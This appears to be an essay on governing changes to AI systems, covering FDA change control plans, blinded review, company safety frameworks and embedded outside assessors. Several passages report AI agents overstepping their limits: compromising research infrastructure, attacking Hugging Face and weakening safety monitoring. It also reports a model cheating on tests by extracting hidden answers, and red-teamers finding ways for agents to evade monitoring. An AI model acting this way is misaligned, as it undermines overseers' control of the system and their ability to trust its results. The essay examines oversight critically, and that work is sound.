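Regulators now also set rules in advance for AI. A company that sells diagnostic AI software may want to retrain it as new scans arrive, but a full application for every significant update would be slow. The FDA lets companies submit a predetermined change control plan with the application for the original product. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make the changes described in the plan without applying again. The FDA drafted guidance on these plans in April 2023 and completed it in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). The latest version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

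As Vecchione explains in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan has three parts: a description of the changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. Consider an invented example, a program that flags suspected bleeding on brain scans so that a doctor looks at those patients first. It catches 90% of bleeds and wrongly flags 8% of other scans. Its maker might submit this plan:

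1. **The changes.** The company will retrain the program up to twice a year with images from newer scanners. The program will still only flag suspected bleeding.
2. **The method.** The company will test each new version once, on 3,000 scans from hospitals that supplied no training data. Radiologists will have labelled those scans without seeing the program's answers. The new version must catch at least 90% of bleeds and wrongly flag no more than 8% of other scans. It must also catch at least 85% of bleeds on each type of scanner.
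3. **The effects.** More false alarms could delay treatment for patients who really are bleeding. The company will watch for this and keep the old version ready so that hospitals can switch back.

The first retrained version catches 94% of bleeds but wrongly flags 10% of other scans. Many doctors might prefer it, and the company would probably argue that the extra false alarms are worth it. But the version doesn't meet the plan's criteria, so the company must improve it or submit a new application. The next version catches 92% of bleeds overall and at least 85% on every type of scanner, and wrongly flags 7% of other scans, so the company can release it straight away. If the company wants the program to detect skull fractures as well, the plan doesn't cover that change, however good the results are.

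Under the plan, people argue about the pass mark before anyone knows which answer will help the company, much as some students in the lawsuit experiment read the evidence before learning which side they were on.

Approval then happens in two stages, with very different answers to the five questions:

| | Approving the plan | Releasing a version under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes it? | The company | The company's developers |
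| Who approves it? | The FDA | The company, by applying the plan |
| Who chooses and pays the approver? | The government, partly with fees from the industry | The company |
| What can the approver see? | The plan and the evidence for the original product | All the test results |
| Who can stop it? | The FDA | The company, or the FDA afterwards |

The company therefore checks its own compliance when it releases a new version. It has to keep records, which FDA inspectors can examine, and it breaks the law if it makes a change outside the plan without a new approval. But the FDA doesn't review each update before it reaches patients. In this respect the company's staff resemble Boeing's authorised representatives.

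A representative at Boeing had to judge whether a flight-control system was safe enough, while the software company's staff only have to compare a few percentages with limits in the plan. This difference matters because it gives a biased employee less room to find reasons for saying yes, though she may still influence which scans go into the test or whether an awkward image counts as unreadable. A detailed plan settles those questions too, and an outside laboratory could hold the test scans and report only the scores.

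A plan can also become less reliable with reuse. If the company tests every update on the same 3,000 scans, its developers gradually learn what scores well on them, even if they never see the scans. After several years, a pass may show only that the program does well on that test. A plan should therefore specify when the company will replace the scans, as well as how often it may attempt the test.

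Plans of this kind would suit routine changes that an AI company's existing tests can measure, such as a cheaper way of running the same model. An outside body could approve the limits once, so the company would not need an independent approver for each change. But a company that writes its own plan can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient, and the advance commitments AI companies have made so far share this weakness.

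### What an AI company could hide from approvers

The easiest fact to hide from an approver is whose change it is. Software can remove the author's name and assign an approver from another team, so that a junior engineer doesn't have to refuse a change she knows is her manager's. In a small company she may recognise the project anyway. It may help her to know whether a person or an AI agent wrote the change, because they tend to make different mistakes, and the company could tell her that without naming the team.

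Reviewers can also judge the versions without knowing which is new. Suppose Ana wants to know whether the cheaper training run has made the model less honest. Both versions answer the same 1,000 requests, and software shuffles the answers and removes anything that identifies the version. Reviewers mark each answer as honest or misleading, and a separate analyst matches the marks to the versions only after they have finished. Reviewers shouldn't see running totals for versions A and B, for the reason the FDA gives in drug trials. Once they notice that B is faster or more polite, they may guess that it is the new one and start to favour it.

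This sort of blinding fails when the difference is obvious. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which assessors had clearly identified the treatment, for example from X-rays showing ceramic material that only one group had received. Judges will recognize a new model just as quickly if it solves problems the old one couldn't attempt, so blinding will work better for small changes than for a new generation of models.

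A third possibility is to hide from approvers whether a change is real. A company can measure how much an approver misses by planting bad changes, like the weapons in airport scans, but it needs more of them than it might expect. If an approver catches 16 of 20 planted changes, or 80%, her true rate could easily be anywhere between 56% and 94%. If one in every 50 changes is planted, she would have to review 1,000 changes to see those 20. A company could plant them more often, or combine the results of many approvers to learn how well the whole process works.

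Somebody has to know which changes are planted, and that person shouldn't work for the team proposing the real ones. The system must also stop a planted change from taking effect if the approver accepts it, as in Anthropic's study of dangerous commands. Planted changes also have to look ordinary. If they all arrive on Monday mornings or come from an account with no history, approvers will learn to recognise them without reading the code.

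Blinding has to leave some facts visible. An approver can't judge a change without knowing what it does, and she usually also needs to know why someone wants it. A reviewer who doesn't know that new training data is meant to make a model more persistent may not think to test whether the model now ignores instructions to stop. Blinding can remove information that would reveal a fault. For example, the Infinity Machine's blind checker couldn't see the scorer, which was running backwards.

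Dividing the work is one way to get the benefits of both blinded and informed review. Blinded reviewers grade the model's behaviour and record their marks. A second group, which knows everything about the change, looks for dangers that the grading might have missed. This group can add objections but can't alter the marks.

Blinding can stop an approver from favouring a colleague or a particular version, but if she works for the company, it doesn't remove her interest in the company's success. Everyone at the company knows that it wants the next model to succeed, and many of them own shares.

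### Changes that nobody foresaw

One objection to fixing rules in advance is that nobody can write rules for a change they haven't imagined. The makers of a brain-scan program can write a plan for retraining it because they know what the next version will do. An AI company may not know what its next model will be able to do until the model exists, and an AI system that designs its own improvements could propose a change that fits none of the company's categories.

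Monitoring committees face a milder version of this problem, because drugs have side effects that no one predicted. A committee can recommend stopping a trial because the drug works only if the evidence meets a threshold fixed in advance. But if it sees an unexpected danger, it can ask for unplanned analyses and recommend a halt on its own judgement. An AI company could likewise require a change to pass every test it had named beforehand, while allowing an approver to refuse the change for a reason no one had thought of.

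Under the FDA's plans for medical software, a change that isn't in the plan similarly needs a new application. If the same rule applied to AI models, an unforeseen change would go to a full review by people outside the team. The review takes time, which gives the team a reason to describe a new kind of change as an old one. Boeing employees did this when they presented MCAS as an addition to the speed trim system. Someone other than the proposer should therefore decide which category a change belongs to.

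The objection is still right about the tests. A model could pass all of them and be dangerous in a way none of them measures, and fixing the tests in advance makes this more likely if the company then stops looking for other problems. Fixed rules can stop people from lowering a standard to suit a result, but they can't ensure that the standard covers the right things.

A company will therefore need to revise its rules, sometimes in the middle of a review. If another trial reveals something important while a drug trial is under way, the FDA wants any proposal to change the current trial to come from people who haven't seen its results broken down by treatment, because they can't choose a change to rescue a drug that is doing badly. Ana's company could follow the same rule. If someone finds a flaw in the honesty test while her model is waiting for approval, the people who repair the test shouldn't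 know whether her model has passed it.

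## How AI companies approve changes to their own systems

AI companies write their own rules for approving changes and choose the people who apply them. Those people have far more to approve than they did two years ago. Claude's share of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The typical engineer there now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this overstates the gain in productivity, but it indicates how much more code there is to read. OpenAI and Google also report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues.

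### What approvers still read

A company can have AI write most of its code and still make every decision itself, so Anthropic also publishes a measure of who does the research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks AI's share of the work, how well people oversee the company's AI agents and where computing power goes. By August 2026, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development and was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can give this approval without understanding what she approves.

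OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, or almost 25 hours of agent activity per person per day. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. A researcher who spent two hours a day checking this work would have about five minutes for each hour of it. Running time is a crude measure, since an agent may spend much of an hour waiting for a program to finish.

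The agents still depend on people. In more than half of the tasks they completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had to intervene at least once. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI says that people set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

Some of those people no longer read the code. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon wrote that "even 1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code", and that staff now have to ask one AI model to read another's output. Selsam, the OpenAI colleague who barely looks at raw code, thinks researchers are losing "the ability and the will to take true ownership" of work that models drive. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Elon Musk said in March that humans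 at his company xAI were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" on improving its models, the Associated Press reported.

These remarks come from a few people, and those who still read every line have less reason to post about it. Bodkin and colleagues looked for the same trend in leading open-source AI projects, where anyone can count reviewers' comments. Code output rose while human review comments per line fell. This pattern fits what the staff describe, though reviewers may comment less because the code has improved.

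### Merging a piece of code

At Anthropic, an engineer typically gives Claude a goal, Claude writes the code, and a separate automated Claude reviewer checks it for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged. The engineer who directs the work also reviews it. Anthropic's account doesn't mention a second person who must approve the change. If there is none, the person who requested the change also approves it, and the only other reviewer is automated, chosen and instructed by the company that wants the code.

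Anthropic tested the automated reviewer on past code changes and found that, had it checked every one, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures on the company's website. This is useful because human reviewers had let all of those bugs through. But Anthropic describes the bugs as its engineers' mistakes. Claude now writes most of the code, so the reviewer mainly has to find mistakes made by a model like itself, and the test doesn't measure how well it does that. Anthropic could measure it by running the same analysis only on failures caused by Claude's code.

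The evidence that Claude needs less checking has a similar weakness. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. But another Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, so a manager who relaxes human review because of that figure is relying on one AI's assessment of another.

People at Anthropic are moving away from individual approvals. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described steps of AI adoption and placed Anthropic on the third, where automatic checks cover routine work and people handle only exceptions. At the fourth step, hundreds or thousands of agents run, and Claude starts most of them. Reviewing only exceptions saves time, but reviewers never see the problems that automatic checks miss, which is also true of Claude Code's permission checks.

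This process may be acceptable for most merges, because an engineer can undo a faulty change to a website. It becomes riskier when the merge changes a training recipe or a safety test.

### Stopping and restarting a training run

OpenAI gave an unusually detailed example of a training decision. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service that ran its training jobs, then restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage, a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model further because early evidence suggested it might have critical hacking abilities.

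So people inside a leading company can stop its most valuable work, at least after a serious incident. OpenAI reports that it strengthened its research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring. It doesn't say who judged these measures sufficient to restart the work, whether that person also ran the training, or what result would have kept the pause in place. An outsider can tell that somebody could stop the run, which answers the fifth of the five questions, but can't answer the second or third.

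Some Astra training continued during the pause. OpenAI says most of the computing power for it went to runs that tested the new safety and security measures, which the company could hardly have tested without training. But an exception for safety tests gives researchers a reason to call their runs safety tests, so someone outside the team has to decide which runs qualify.

Consent can also be unclear at a much lower level. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

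### Letting a new model work inside the company

A company usually starts using a new model before the public can. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to Claude Mythos Preview before its release. Internal use involves no customers, but it puts the new model to work on its successor. By the time anyone decides whether to release the model, it may already have written code and run experiments for the next one.

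Rules that apply only at release miss much of the risk. Bodkin and colleagues note that recent high-profile incidents involved unreleased models. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety framework to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also covers important agents that only its own staff use.

It is hard to find a disinterested person to make this decision. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the typical respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat smaller, but almost everyone qualified to judge whether the model was safe to use would still have found their own work much easier if they could use it. Ben would also gain, even though he had no stake in Ana's training run.

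A proposal by Lifland and colleagues, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, would require a company to wait before using a new model for AI research. The delay would give the approver time to examine the model before her colleagues depended on it, when refusing is easiest, but she would still have the same stake in the outcome.

### Who recommends and who decides

The three companies have written frameworks for their most serious decisions, which link a model's dangerous abilities to the protections it must have. These are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The companies revise them often. The table describes versions from 2025, but Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

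| | Anthropic (May 2025) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends? | Staff who report on the model, with comments from other experts | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company staff | Staff who draw up a response plan |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council |
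| Who can overrule the decision? | The board, under its general powers | The board, which the framework expressly allows to reverse it | Not specified |
| What reaches the board? | The decision, the report and the comments, before the company goes ahead | Whatever the board's safety committee asks to see | Not specified |

In all three, the people who approve changes work for the company that wants the model. They have excellent access to information and the power to stop a change, which the auditors in Gujarat and the reviewers at JPMorgan lacked in different ways. But these employees are much weaker on the other aspects of independence.

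An approver's independence is most clearly in doubt when they helped build the system under review. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, became the company's Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. Few people understand Anthropic's models better, but the role has him judging systems that his own research helped produce. Staw's experiment suggests that people find it hardest to reconsider choices they made themselves.

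OpenAI's appointment process gives members of its Safety Advisory Group little independence. The company's leaders choose the members and can reject their advice, and a member who objects too often can lose the post. Google DeepMind's councils spread the decision over more people, which protects each of them from blame or pressure, but all of them work for Google. None of the frameworks requires approvers to record their verdict before hearing the chief executive's view.

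The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board is the closest thing to an approver outside management. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, left it in 2024. The committee can delay a release until the company meets its conditions. But it depends on managers for evidence, and its few part-time members can't follow the thousands of smaller changes made to a model before it reaches them. Even Michael Teal, who worked full time on Boeing's 737 MAX, lacked crucial facts about MCAS, the plane's flight-control software.

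### Shares, votes and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

AI companies often pay employees partly in shares, so refusing a change can directly cost an approver money. That cost has been easy to calculate at Anthropic since November 2026, when the company sold shares to the public at $83. By 4 December they were trading about 45% higher, according to Fortune. At that price, an approver's 20,000 shares would be worth about $2.4 million. If refusing to approve a new model lowered the price by 5%, the approver would lose about $120,000.

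Ana's financial interest can bias her even if she isn't greedy. The students who played auditors in Bazerman and colleagues' experiments had much less at stake and were still biased. A daily stock price also reminds her of that interest far more often than a private company's occasional valuations would. The incentive is weaker at Google because it also sells advertising and cloud computing, so one AI model has less effect on the company's value.

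Owning shares can also make an approver more cautious, because a disaster would lower the share price. This incentive works best when harm would appear quickly and investors could trace it to the company. It works badly for faults that pass unnoticed into later models, or for harm to people who own no shares.

Anthropic's founders designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust partly to offset such pressures. The trustees elect a majority of the board and may not directly hold company stock. Their interests are much more independent of the company's than those of anyone else in its structure. But executives approve models, and the trustees influence them only through the board, so a trustee who disliked an approval could do little about it at the time. Replacing a director might affect later decisions.

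The founders have a more direct form of power. Fortune reported in October 2026 that a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except electing the Trust's directors. Each founder has promised to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing that vote. The promise reduces what they personally gain from a higher share price, but they still have an interest in one, because a founder who intends to give shares to charity will usually want the charity to receive more. The Trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

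The Trust therefore protects against a board that neglects safety for years. A company that wanted the same independence for the people who approve changes to its AI systems could pay them in cash and let the trustees decide who appoints and dismisses them. Neither step would require the trustees to understand the technical details of training.

### Promises to stop

Biased approvers have less influence if the company has already committed to what it will do. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

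One company could pause immediately, but Anthropic has since said that this "accomplishes much less" than a joint pause, because it would only change which company was in front. If the companies that overtook it were less careful, everyone could end up less safe. Anthropic thinks a slowdown would probably be good for the world, and expects that it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Such an agreement would have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who judges whether those conditions are met.

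Critics object that Anthropic warns about an AI race while taking part in it. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November 2026 called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision. Scientific American reports that the company's warnings can look like business strategy to sceptics. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry closely, takes the danger seriously and argues that the companies could choose to stop.

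Anthropic's argument is a reasonable account of what one company's pause would achieve, but a weaker reason for dropping the promise. A precommitment is meant to hold when it becomes hard to keep, and competition was always the most likely thing to make it hard. Under the policy as of May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Trust. So the people the promise was supposed to bind could propose removing it, and the Trust, the most independent body in the structure, had to be consulted but could not veto the changes.

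In a November 2026 filing, Anthropic disclosed that it may be about to reach its threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had examined the company's mid-July models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold. If informed people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, whoever interprets the threshold has much of the power that the precommitment was supposed to take away.

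OpenAI's 2025 framework defines its highest threshold for self-improvement partly with a number, which is harder to reinterpret than a verbal description. AI would have to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that comparable progress took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. For comparison, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led to a central estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

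That threshold is clear, but it would be confirmed late. OpenAI's example of the faster pace is a new generation in four weeks, so a company that waited three months to confirm that pace would have built about three new generations by then. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, but it would make that judgement itself, while under pressure to keep up with the rival.

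Some researchers doubt that any precise line can work. In a survey of 25 AI researchers cited by Bodkin and colleagues, one objected that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the risk of an intelligence explosion. A company might stay under a speed limit and still lose track of what its models are doing. This is a good reason to use several measures, including measures of how well people understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues observe that Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on automation but haven't proposed levels at which those figures would trigger a limit.

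Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies adopt common limits and promise not to pass each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would rest partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea and published Anthropic's own figures in reply, but warns that using loss has drawbacks. It doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became much better at writing code. Common limits would still answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone if each company could check that the others were complying.

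### Whether independent approval is too slow

Competition is also the main argument against independent approvers. Someone from outside the team needs time to learn what a change does, and a rival may be training its next model in the meantime. Anthropic already finds that human code review is a bottleneck, which it explains by Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that when one part of a process speeds up, the remaining parts limit its pace.

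When AI speeds up the rest of a project, extra review lengthens the project by a larger percentage. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which ten are review. Doubling the review adds 10% to the total. If AI makes the other 90 hours of work ten times faster, the project takes nine hours plus ten of review, and doubling the review adds 53%, even though the change being reviewed is no safer than before.

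This is a strong reason not to send every change to an independent approver, but it is much weaker for the few changes that matter most, because a decision to train a successor comes up rarely and teams can work on other things while they wait. OpenAI's experience in August supports this. In the week after it restricted Astra, the computing power devoted to models of that class fell by 59.2%, while that devoted to other models rose by 17.2%, making up about 85% of the loss. Those figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total and that, although OpenAI lost time on its most advanced model, its total use of computing power fell by only around 2%.

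The same figures give reason to doubt that a pause would improve safety. If researchers move their computing power to other models, the company may keep improving its methods and apply them to the restricted model later. An approver who can stop only one named model therefore has less control than she seems to. OpenAI itself suggests that discussions of pace should cover where the computing power goes.

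Some forms of independence also delay a project more than others. Paying approvers in cash and letting someone outside the project appoint them take no time away from it, and writing down a verdict before a meeting takes minutes. Most of the delay comes from requiring approvers who didn't build the system and who gather their own information, because they have to learn the system and run their own tests. A company that rejects independence altogether because of competition also gives up the measures that would barely slow it down.

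In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes mandatory outside testing of the leading models, with a government able to block or reverse a release, as in the FAA's oversight of aviation. He supports this even though he expects governments to act slowly. A rule that applied to every developer in a country would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of being careful, but developers abroad would still have an advantage. Because the proposal centres on release, a model could also spend months helping to build its successor before the government had to decide anything.

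Outsiders can learn a company's systems before a change is ready for approval. Someone who had already spent six months among the company's researchers could judge a new training run much sooner than a newcomer could. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to bringing in outside evaluators on roughly those terms.

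## Outside assessors inside AI companies

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with access to its systems and staff. Ideally, the assessor comes to know a system almost as well as its builders do, without sharing their reasons for wanting it approved. Anthropic pledged in 2026 to admit assessors with the same access as employees, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Altman made the promise after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

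Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model (one whose aims differ from its developers') might also try to tamper with its successor while only company staff are using it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to work as an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is sound.

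*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. The Next Web had earlier reported that Anthropic pays Faculty, and that Anthropic had conceded in its announcement that this isn't how the arrangement should work. Admitting a conflict of interest doesn't remove it, and advisers in the coin-jar experiment gave even more slanted advice when they had to disclose theirs.

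### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's list of what they may receive, depending on each assessment's needs. The list includes saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the researchers responsible.

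| Assessor | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model as it trains | Models' internal workings, which it studies with its own software |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model saved during the run, samples of its behaviour and monitoring records |
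| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests |

OpenAI's researchers and their agents still propose changes to its models, and its executives still approve them. The assessors supply evidence about those decisions but take no part in them.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, gives the fullest account of the terms. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. OpenAI covers the computing costs and lends Transluce devices and workspace, but Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, so OpenAI can't influence it by threatening to withhold a fee. OpenAI can still decide whether to invite Transluce back. The two intend to carry out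 a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

Goodfire's position is more ambiguous. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the work looks a lot like contracting. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Helping a company's engineers find faults during training may do more good than reporting them afterwards. But people who helped repair a model lose some of their independence of authorship if they later judge it.

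The terms that Transluce published give it no power to stop a training run or a release. It can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its complete findings. The committee can delay a release, so an assessor's warning could stop a release if it persuaded the part-time members in time. But a finding about a six-week-old training recipe may reach them after the company has built on that recipe.

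### What employees can see and assessors can't

Transluce says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more as the work proceeds, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is a useful safeguard because the public can learn something from a refusal, but it doesn't cover evidence that the assessors never learn about.

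Employees usually learn of such evidence from one another. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to staff. None had access to Slack, the messaging software OpenAI's employees use to discuss their work. Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots."

OpenAI also keeps a list of employees who may speak to Apollo. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. At Boeing, the employee who asked about the single sensor was an authorised representative whom the FAA could in principle have consulted. An OpenAI engineer with a similar worry would need to be on the list already, or accept that the company would find out about the conversation.

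Another rule, which Mowshowitz quotes from Apollo, bars the assessors from publishing what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or they can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule gives the company a say over the evidence most likely to embarrass it, though there is a fair reason for it, since one employee can be mistaken about a project and a company shouldn't have to answer for every rumour.

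OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said it was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both claims are compatible with the criticism, because the access is deeper than outside evaluators have usually had but not as deep as Altman promised. Mowshowitz similarly welcomes the programme as voluntary work with credible partners but argues that it doesn't meet the September pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling commitments under what Mowshowitz calls the White House Accord, and didn't mention the pledge.

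### The dismissal of three safety researchers

By 9 October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. NPR reports that the three said afterwards they were worried OpenAI was retreating from its promise about embedded assessors. When the company announced the four agreements, Korbak wrote that it wanted to "quietly walk back" what Altman had said. He thinks embedded auditing works only if the auditors really have an employee's access and aren't there to do one specific job.

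Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals show the risk of leaving safety to the companies. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out, and the three former employees are in a dispute with the company they are criticising, so none of the four is a neutral witness. The timing of the dismissals doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed the employees. However, Korbak's description of the access agrees with that of Transluce, which had reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

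Whatever OpenAI's reasons, the dismissals may discourage other employees from talking to assessors. Boeing's representatives worried about the consequences of reporting that they had been pressured, even though the FAA had given them a formal role, and an OpenAI engineer has less protection than they did. An agreement with an assessor would therefore be stronger if it barred the company from punishing employees for what they tell the assessor and let someone outside management investigate complaints.

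### Secrecy as a reason for redaction

In September, Amodei said that companies shouldn't edit an outside evaluator's main findings before publication, and OpenAI made a similar promise within days. Until at least 5 October, both companies privately wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited by Reuters, whose report Stan relays. They feared that assessors working inside could carry trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

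Companies have reason to fear the publication of detailed assessments. A competitor might need only a few weeks to copy a training method that took a year to develop, and somebody could exploit gaps in a company's monitoring before they were closed. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. Security researchers follow a similar practice, which is sensible as long as the delay has a fixed end. Otherwise a company could postpone a damaging report by saying that the repair isn't finished.

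A company's need for secrecy justifies withholding details more often than conclusions. Suppose an assessor discovers that the two million examples in Ana's training data teach the model to report unfinished work as complete. The company may have good grounds for hiding how its agent generated the examples. It could still let the assessor publish that a change to the training data made the model less honest, since a rival would learn almost nothing about the method from that.

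The agreement with Apollo partly reflects this distinction. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control of its report, and OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Both assessors may explain how redactions affected their conclusions. Under both agreements, it is still difficult to tell whether information is confidential or just embarrassing, and the company makes the first judgement.

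Transluce also can't publish any results about models that only OpenAI uses. For anyone concerned with self-modification, this is a larger loss than the redactions, because such models can write code and run experiments for their successors. The board committee will see those results, which is the better part of the arrangement. Secrecy can be a good reason to keep results from competitors, but not from the people who decide whether to go ahead.

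Earlier evaluators accepted tighter company control over what they published. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR confidential information, received a private report and approved what METR could disclose. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published summary. The summary still reports that METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. Company approval therefore doesn't always produce a flattering report, but readers can't know what the summary contained before OpenAI reviewed it.

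Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, findings and publications, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it doesn't want to approve whole reports and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts. Reuters also saw a contract stating that the labs already using it let review firms publish confidential details without the company's consent. If that is accurate, companies that strictly control evaluators' reports do so by choice, since outside evaluation can be done without such control.

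One idea under discussion is to ban assessors from working at two companies at once. This would protect secrets, but there are only a few leading AI companies, and an assessor who can have only one as a client has more to lose by offending it. She also couldn't notice when one company skipped a check that another performed. A waiting period between assignments would protect recent secrets and reduce her independence less.

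### What METR established at OpenAI and Anthropic

Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors the AI agents that work inside the company. METR published the results in October 2026 as *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. The researchers found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring any reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI has since written, in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), that it monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The July security incident had also given OpenAI a reason to make this change, so the test may not have been the only cause.

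Assessors can answer this kind of question well because whether the monitoring covered a training run is a matter of fact, and a demonstration that an agent can evade it doesn't depend on the company's opinion. Someone testing only the finished model could not have discovered the gap. But METR described the system as it stood on 21 July and published on 22 October, after the company had changed it.

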